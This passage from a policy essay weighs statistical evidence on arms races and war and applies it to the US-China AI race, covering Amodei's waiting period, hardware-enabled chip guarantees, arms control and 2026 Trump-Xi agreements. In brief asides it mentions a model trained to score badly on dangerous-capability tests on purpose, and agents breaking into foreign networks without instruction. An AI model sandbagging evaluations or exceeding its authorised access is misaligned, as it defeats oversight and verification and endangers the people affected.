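Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining several measures of an arms race with several lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation to war, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. When Sample applied Diehl's measure to 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 3,000 tries.

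So a dispute after an arms race was about three times as likely to become a war as other disputes, whereas Wallace's figures implied 19 times. About three-quarters of the disputes after arms races did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within the next five years.

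*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the research from major powers to smaller states. Across Sample's later work, the link between arms races and war holds before 1945 but not afterwards. Nuclear weapons are a possible reason, since they make war between major powers much more destructive. But major powers have hardly fought each other since 1945, so a test limited to them could easily miss a link that still existed.

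### Whether arms races cause wars or just precede them

All these studies start with disputes. If arming deters attack, many disputes never begin and so never enter the data. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. The racing pairs have ten disputes, three of which become wars. The others have 40 disputes, four of which become wars. A study of disputes would show that 30% became wars after a race and only 10% without one, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

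Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races without looking at disputes. They studied strategic rivals, pairs of states that saw each other as competitors and threats, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars, so the earlier results did not arise simply because the data left out cases where deterrence succeeded.

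Hostility could still cause both the arming and the war. Suppose 50 of Sample's 257 disputes were between bitter enemies and each had a 40% chance of becoming a war, while the other 207 each had a 5% chance. Suppose too that arms races had no effect on these chances but preceded 35 of the disputes between bitter enemies and only 18 of the others. We would then expect about 28% of the disputes preceded by arms races to become wars, compared with about 8% of the rest.

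| | Disputes between bitter enemies | Other disputes | Expected wars | Share becoming wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 35 | 18 | 14.9 | 28% |
| No arms race | 15 | 189 | 15.5 | 8% |

These shares are almost the same as the 26% and 8% that Sample found, although arms races cause nothing in the example. Sample's result is therefore compatible with a large effect of arms races or with none.

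Gibler and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals, and by modeling the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes. But some rivals are much more hostile than others, and hostility between the same rivals can change greatly from one decade to the next. In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl argued that researchers need to study arms races as part of the rivalry in which they occur. A long rivalry gives two governments reasons both to arm and to fight. Political scientists still disagree about whether an arms race adds any danger of its own.

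Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, describe three ways to explain a link between arms races and war. The link could be direct, if having more weapons makes leaders readier to fight. It could be indirect, if a race has some other effect that leads to war, such as strengthening hardliners in each government. Or it could be spurious, if something else causes both the race and the war. An arms-control treaty could make war less likely in the first two cases but not in the third, unless the talks themselves reduced hostility between the rivals.

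Spending figures alone don't show whether a government fears attack or is planning one, and motives are hard to put into a data set. Nioutsikos proposes dividing the history of each pair of states into periods by how intense their rivalry was, and working out the normal level of military spending in each. Researchers could then identify build-ups above that level and look for evidence of what each government wanted, though the work would be slow.

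### Military spending and conflict ten years later

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied all military spending, whether or not a rival was also arming, using data on 161 countries over 75 years. They compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of anything permanent about it, such as a hostile neighbour. A 12% rise in spending, the size of a typical yearly change, had no clear effect on conflict in the next few years. Ten years later, the chance of conflict was about 2% lower than average, a proportional reduction that would lower a 26% chance to about 25.4%.

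Reverse causality is a problem here too, because governments that expect a war spend more beforehand. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that this makes spending look more dangerous than it is, so its true effect on conflict is probably at least as favourable as their estimate. Their argument is reasonable for the years just before a war but less convincing over ten or 20 years, when many other things about a country can change.

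Their main result also has little to do with great powers. They count any conflict that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, and most of these are between a government and rebels. The reduction comes entirely from these civil conflicts. They found no discernible effect on conflicts between states.

They also studied pairs of countries that had been in conflict at some point since 1948, using the two countries' combined spending. This spending had no statistically significant effect on direct fighting between them, though the data included only 40 such conflicts. They found a reduction of about 5% after ten years only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as helping the other country's enemies.

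Combined spending is a poor test of Powell's model because it doesn't show how spending is divided between the rivals. If two rivals each raise their spending from $100 billion to $150 billion, the total rises from $200 billion to $300 billion and the balance stays the same. If only one of them raises its spending, to $200 billion, the total is also $300 billion, but that side now spends twice as much as the other. Powell's model implies that the second change is much more dangerous.

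In democracies, a 12% rise in military spending was associated with a 3.6% lower chance of conflict in the long run, while in autocracies it was associated with a 0.84% higher chance. Higher spending by all sides also made the conflicts that did happen deadlier, with 1.8% more battle deaths each year. The difference between democracies and autocracies, too, comes from data in which most conflicts are civil wars, so it may offer little support for Anthropic's preference for a democratic leader in AI.

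### Parity, preponderance and Allison's 16 cases

Statistical studies have not settled whether equal or unequal power is safer. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared the distribution of power among the major powers with the amount of war from 1820 to 1965. They found that there was less war in the nineteenth century when power was spread more evenly, but less in the twentieth when a few states held more of it.

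Studies of pairs of states give more support to preponderance. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler looked at the strongest contenders for world leadership between 1860 and 1975. They found no wars in the four cases where one state was clearly stronger, and none in the six where the two were about equal but neither was overtaking the other. Where one was overtaking the other, five of the ten cases ended in war. This fits Powell's model as well as power transition theory, because the wars came when power was shifting. But the pattern rests on just 20 cases, some of which involve the same world wars.

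In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), Bremer compared pairs of states of every size from 1816 to 1965. War was less likely when one side was overwhelmingly stronger, but whether the two states were neighbours mattered much more. Most of these pairs did not consist of two great powers. Luxembourg has little reason to fight Germany, for example, and peace between them does not show that a clear leader makes great-power rivalry safer.

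The best-known count is in *Destined for War* (2017), where the political scientist Graham Allison lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and finds that 12 ended in war. Allison does not claim that war between the United States and China is inevitable, but people often cite the 75% figure to suggest that it is likely.

Critics object to several of Allison's cases. He treats Japan as a rising power that threatened the United States before 1941, although Japan's economy was several times smaller. He treats the First World War as a German challenge to Britain, although in 1914 German leaders were at least as worried about Russia's rise. Some of the peaceful cases are also doubtful, such as Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s, because Germany, Britain and France were military allies throughout.

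Of the 14 cases before 1945, 12 ended in war, but neither of the two later cases did. Two cases are far too few to show that nuclear weapons prevent such wars, but they make 75% a questionable estimate of the risk of war between two nuclear powers.

Allison's count also lacks a comparison group. Wallace at least compared disputes that followed an arms race with disputes that did not. To show that rising powers cause wars, a researcher would need to know how often great powers fought when neither was overtaking the other. Great powers fought very often in the eighteenth century. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) uses a list with 20 wars between great powers from 1648 to 1789, about one every seven years. Several of Allison's cases last for decades, so two leading states of that time could easily have fought during one even if their relative power had never changed.

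### Whether wars are more common when attack is easier

Fearon himself asked whether technology that makes attack easier also makes war more frequent, as many scholars believed. He used the wars themselves as evidence, because it is hard to judge from a list of weapons whether attack or defence has the advantage. Tanks can be used for both, and the effect of a new rifle might offset that of a new railway. Long wars with many sieges and few decisive battles suggest that defence was strong, and short wars with decisive battles suggest the opposite.

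| Period | Wars between great powers | Wars per year | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1789 | 20 | 0.14 | 6 years |
| 1815–1913 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.4 years |

Before the French Revolution, improved fortresses made it slow and expensive to take territory. Napoleon's mass armies, and later railways, made quick victories possible. Attack was easier in the nineteenth century by Fearon's measure, yet great powers fought each other less than a third as often. If the underlying rate of war had been the same in both periods, the chance of so few wars in the nineteenth century would have been only about 1%.

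Fearon's explanation is that decisive wars are frightening. An eighteenth-century king who lost a war usually gave up a town or a province and kept his throne. After Napoleon, a government that lost a battle or two might see an enemy army in its capital. Fearon cites a study of wars from 1815 to 1975 in which 29.5% of losing governments were violently replaced during the war or within three years. The figure was 44% for losing governments that had started the war.

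He illustrates the effect with two states that each value a share x of the territory at √x, so losing some territory matters more to them than gaining the same amount. If war gives each an even chance of taking everything or losing everything, its expected value is 0.5, the same as holding 25% of the territory for certain. If war has a third, equally likely outcome, a draw that leaves each with half, the expected value rises to 0.57, the same as holding 32%. Each state would therefore accept as little as 25% to avoid a decisive war but would insist on 32% if a draw were possible, so the range of peaceful settlements is wider when war is riskier.

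Some of Fearon's evidence points the other way. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbours or states separated by less than 150 miles of water, and distance makes attack harder. Nuclear weapons also make conquest very difficult, and no great powers have fought a major war since several of them acquired large arsenals. Fearon is also cautious about his main comparison, because much else changed after 1815. The great powers had negotiated a new settlement in Vienna, and monarchs had begun to fear revolution at home. His comparison contains 24 wars but only two periods, so it cannot separate the effect of military technology from that of the other changes.

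He also warns against confusing an advantage for attackers in general with an advantage for one state. If Germany learns to use tanks before France does, power shifts towards Germany. The offence-defence balance changes only if attack is still easier once both sides have learned. An AI weapon that only one country had would shift power in this sense, so Fearon's finding is no reason to expect such a weapon to keep the peace.

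Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but tend to be short and less destructive. With a moderate advantage, states have to spend heavily to deter attack, and the wars that do happen are long and destructive. Fearon and Trager could both be right, because Fearon measures how often great powers fight, while Trager measures their total losses from arming and fighting.

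Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that from 1960 to 2008 arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war did, because nearly every state arms nearly all the time while wars are rare. An arms race can therefore do great harm even if nobody fights. But no nuclear war took place in that period, and a single one between nuclear powers could reverse the comparison.

### Why none of this measures the speed of technology

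Most of these studies measure military spending, which can rise without any change in technology, as when a country doubles its infantry but keeps the same rifles. In *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson distinguished between how fast an arms race is going and whether it is speeding up, and thought races that kept speeding up were the dangerous ones. Later researchers have mostly measured only how fast spending grows. Even a good measure of whether budgets were growing faster and faster would not show how quickly weapons were becoming obsolete.

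Military budgets are a particularly poor measure of AI development, because private companies pay for most of it. Even those companies' spending on chips might not have shown Anthropic's recent speed-up.

Great-power wars are also too rare for statistical studies to detect any but very large effects. Suppose fast technological change doubled the yearly risk of such a war from 4% to 8%. On average, there would then be four wars in a century of slow change and eight in a century of fast change. If speed made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about 19% of the time. Even two hundred years of perfect data could therefore fail to reveal that fast change had doubled the risk.

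Cause and effect are as hard to separate for technology as for spending. Governments speed up military research when they expect to fight. Britain developed radar quickly in the late 1930s because it feared German bombers, and the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. A study that simply compared the pace of military invention with the frequency of war would find a correlation, partly because the danger of war had prompted the inventions.

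Huntington (1958), a study of 13 arms races in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, came closer than most later work to examining technology itself. The political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which each side builds more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which each side tries to replace its weapons with better ones. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war because they impose a growing burden on the population and the side with more resources eventually pulls ahead. In a qualitative race, each major invention makes the old stockpiles less valuable and gives both sides something like a fresh start, as the *Dreadnought* did.

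If Huntington was right, rapid innovation could be safer than a steady accumulation of existing weapons. But he had only 13 cases, and classifying each as a quantitative or qualitative race takes judgement. The longest qualitative race was the nuclear one between the United States and the Soviet Union, where fear of nuclear war could explain the peace better than the pace of innovation. Innovation that makes a stockpile less valuable is also less reassuring to a leading state that was relying on it for safety.

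A better test would measure the speed of technological change without relying on budgets, for example by counting the years a front-line aircraft or warship remained a match for the newest ones. It would cover every pair of great powers, including those that had no disputes. It would record the size of the gap between them separately from which power led, because the claim is that fast change is dangerous regardless of either. It would also use changes in speed that the rivalry did not cause. For example, better civilian engines improved military aircraft everywhere, including in countries with no particular reason to expect a war.

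Researchers have made some of these improvements, but not all of them together. Bell and Johnson's forecasts of future strength come closest to measuring the shift that a declining state fears, though they do not show whether technology caused it. In a University of Michigan thesis, Mikelson separates the weapons and forces a country already has from what it adds each year, because yearly spending responds strongly to the threat of war. J Andrés Gannon has compiled data on the types of military equipment that most countries held from 1970 to 2014, which could show how quickly armed forces replaced old technology with new.

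Gannon's data begin after the last large war between major powers, so a study that used them would have to look at disputes and crises instead. Going further back would add wars but still leave few independent observations of the speed of technological change. Six great powers form 15 pairs, which over 20 decades gives 300 observations, one for each pair in each decade. But new technology tends to reach all the great powers at around the same time, so on speed these would amount to little more than 20 separate observations, one for each decade.

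## Slowing down, openness and reassurance between rivals

If speed makes rivalry dangerous, slowing down should reduce the danger no matter who is ahead, and so should anything that makes the two sides less afraid of each other. If the danger comes from a narrow gap between the rivals, the same measures could backfire, because a slowdown may let the trailing state catch up and openness may help it do so. Governments could also prepare to survive the transition without trying to slow it, whoever leads.

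### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider measures to control the pace of development.

Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Without the wait, each new model immediately speeds up work on the next, so progress keeps accelerating. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Researchers could still use older models in the meantime, so progress would continue, but people would have time to study the new model before it helped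 build its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei calls this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects less from the training delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's research continues. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

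Those figures are the middle of very wide ranges. They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A law that covered only significant improvements would give developers a reason to advance in many small steps.

### Whether slowing down gives away the lead

If American developers waited while Chinese developers carried on at full speed, Lifland's estimates imply that the average American lead would shrink from seven months to about five by the time AI could fully automate AI research, and to between two and three and a half months by the time it could do nearly all white-collar work. In the Armstrong model, this is a sensible way to use a lead, because the United States stays in front and has used the extra months for precautions. Anyone who thinks near-parity causes wars would see a danger in the two countries being nearly level when AI is that capable.

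Amodei wants to avoid that outcome by slowing China down too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he backs limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei also wants China to cooperate on safety, and restrictions meant to keep China behind are unlikely to make it less afraid. If mutual fear is the main danger, these restrictions work against the rest of his plan.

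If both countries halved their pace, the leader's advantage in capability would not shrink, and the follower would need 14 months instead of seven to make up the same amount of progress. The objection that slowing down gives away a lead therefore applies only when one country slows down alone.

Anthropic's 14-day wait, however, covers only models that advance the frontier. If both countries adopted a similar rule, it would restrict only the leader until the follower caught up. That might lead China to accept such a rule and Washington to reject it.

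Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and a country might gain much of that time by itself if it had a good lead and could restrict its rival's access to chips. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than any American lead would last, so China would have to take part in a slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

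The plan also faces domestic objections. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that it gives officials power to block AI systems but doesn't explain who would control those officials. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow might also protect those companies from competitors.

Even if Congress passed the plan, China would have trouble telling whether American companies were obeying it. Satellites can show that a data centre is running, but not whether a new model inside it is doing research. Amodei relies on evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Zvi says companies have not quite given evaluators that much access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. China would also have to trust evaluators chosen by its rival.

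### Hardware that could prove what a chip has done

Governments could rely less on each other's inspectors if the chips themselves produced evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second "guarantee" processor. All data going to or from the chip would pass through this processor, which could use a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the key and could no longer sign anything.

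The processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single statement, such as that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train. The rival could check the statement without learning the exact amount or how the model worked. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, this would raise the chance of detecting a secret programme without exposing the secrets of a legal one.

The devices could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run until several governments had approved it. In principle they might enforce Amodei's wait by letting a new model run only on chips outside the research department until the 90 days were over.

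Both sides would have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, so China would have reason to doubt an American device. The two countries could design one together and justify every choice to each other. If they trusted each other too little for that, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results. Using two processors might add 10% to the price of a chip instead of 5%.

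They would also need inspectors in the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. The more devices have been compromised, the more likely the sample is to include at least one of them.

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

In the earlier example of secret arming, the rival needed a 75% chance of detecting the programme to deter it. Sampling alone would give that chance if about 1,400 devices were compromised and the tests always recognised a compromised device. Huawei's Horinger site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, so a state that tried to build a site of that size with compromised devices would almost certainly be caught. But a spy might need to compromise only one chip to copy a powerful model out of the system, and sampling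 would be very unlikely to detect it.

Existing chips are a bigger problem at first. A state could follow the rules on its new chips and train a forbidden model on its old ones, and ChinaTalk is confident only that its estimate of China's stock is within a factor of ten of the true number. The Institute for Progress expects China's supply to nearly double in 2027. If the supply kept doubling every year, and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the old chips would make up about half of it after one year and a quarter after two. The problem would therefore shrink fairly quickly, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce roughly 20 years' worth of ordinary technological progress in the same two years.

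Some promises would be hard to check even with perfect hardware. A limit on training compute would probably have missed Anthropic's recent speed-up, which had other causes. Governments could agree to limit a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer could train the model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. They are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure.

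Someone who wants a clear leader could welcome hardware that catches cheating and still object to other uses of it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the leader could let its best model run on sealed chips in the rival's territory. The rival could use the model privately but could not copy or change it, and the leader could not take it back. China would have less to fear from an American breakthrough if it could use the result, but the United States would have given up some of the advantage that is supposed to keep the peace.

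### Why AI is hard to control by treaty

An inspector can count missile silos without learning much about the rest of a country's economy. AI is different because the same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army. To tell which it was doing, an inspector would have to look at its data and users, which would reveal commercial and military secrets. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose too much.

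They propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of controlling all AI. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to set common standards for military systems, such as watermarks that others could verify, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Governments might pay more for approved products and help companies meet the standards, and the cartel could exclude non-compliant companies from valuable markets. The sealed chips could also help prove that a civilian model ran only in known civilian data centres.

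The cartel would be easier to start than a universal treaty because it would not need every country to join. But it would need the main suppliers of military AI, including China. An American-led cartel without China might widen the gap between its members and everyone else. A supporter of a clear leader might like that, but Beijing would see it as another attempt to hold China back.

Members could also cheat by using unmarked civilian AI for military work. Anyone can download a model with published weights, and an intelligence agency has little reason to tell its rival it has done so. Civilian and military AI use are already hard to tell apart. In the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one.

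The proposal best addresses the fear that a rival is secretly building AI weapons. It does much less about an intelligence explosion at a private company, where the work would reasonably be classed as civilian but could still transform the balance of power.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy requires less agreement than any of these proposals. They model it on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack still works afterwards, so its owner does not have to fire at the first warning. They want the American AI industry to be similarly hard to knock out, and the armed forces to be able to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The United States could start without China's agreement and without knowing how fast AI will advance.

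The earlier calculation of when an attack is worthwhile shows how this could help. The attacker expected to lose 0.4 of everything at stake if its rival succeeded, and had a 50% chance of preventing that by attacking, so it would accept up to a 20% risk of nuclear war. If better protection cut the attack's chance of success to 25%, the expected benefit of attacking would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Subtracting the 0.02 the attacker would lose from the attack itself leaves 0.08. Since it would lose 0.9 in a nuclear war, it would accept only about a 9% risk of one. If it had also found ways to live with its rival's AI, and so expected to lose only 0.2 if its rival succeeded, it would accept only about a 3% risk.

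The strategy would work best if both countries followed it, because the United States can protect its own data centres but only China can make China less vulnerable to American AI. Each would then have less reason to attack or to cut corners to finish first. In the Armstrong model, a leader can take more precautions when neither side fears losing so much.

Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues adds that the leader could reassure and reward its rival, for example by sharing technology, so that the rival would prefer peace to attacking. This could reduce China's expected loss directly, but it would also narrow the gap. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy doesn't require the leader to share anything.

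Resilience could still increase fear. A cyber unit that can disable a Chinese AI weapon can probably disable other Chinese systems, and Beijing might see the unit as preparation for an attack. The defences might also come too late, because hardening a power grid or replacing vulnerable software by ordinary methods takes years, and a very fast transition might be over before much of the work was done. Frelinger and Mueller do not propose restricting the pace of progress, so the country would have to be able to adapt at whatever speed AI developed.

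Surviving an attack also doesn't help much if a company loses control of its own AI. Better-protected networks might limit the damage from a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but they would be a poor substitute for noticing the problem before anyone switched the system on, which is the purpose of Amodei's waiting period.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither government has agreed to slow down. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump said AI would be a big topic but he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He said China's position was the same. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

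At the White House, Xi sounded more cautious than Trump and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". But Beijing remained unfriendly to Amodei's plan. Alberto quotes the *Global Times* accusing Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance.

China's leaders can believe that AI might escape human control and still reject a slowdown that an American company proposes alongside tighter chip controls. Even a fair joint slowdown would keep China in second place for longer. Some Chinese scientists do support coordination. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and warned that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes.

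The September visit mainly produced agreements on communication. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

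The channel could be useful if, for example, agents from an American company broke into Chinese networks without anyone telling them to. Washington could tell Beijing that the break-in was an accident before Beijing mistook it for an attack. But a government that really had attacked would also call it an accident, so Washington would need to send evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and left unclear which incidents it covers and what information each side would share.

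In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the pledge both as covering "any military decisions" and as only ruling out launching a "major military operation" without a human. The difference matters because a small clash between drones could start a crisis without being a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

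The pledge could reduce the risk of Brundage's "flash war" between automated systems. It would not have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, because humans were involved throughout that decision and still nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake.

Competition over chips has intensified. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a million of its 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad, so losing all of this capacity would remove more than a third of its computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military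 pledge was unrelated to that competition. He and other officials expect Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled.
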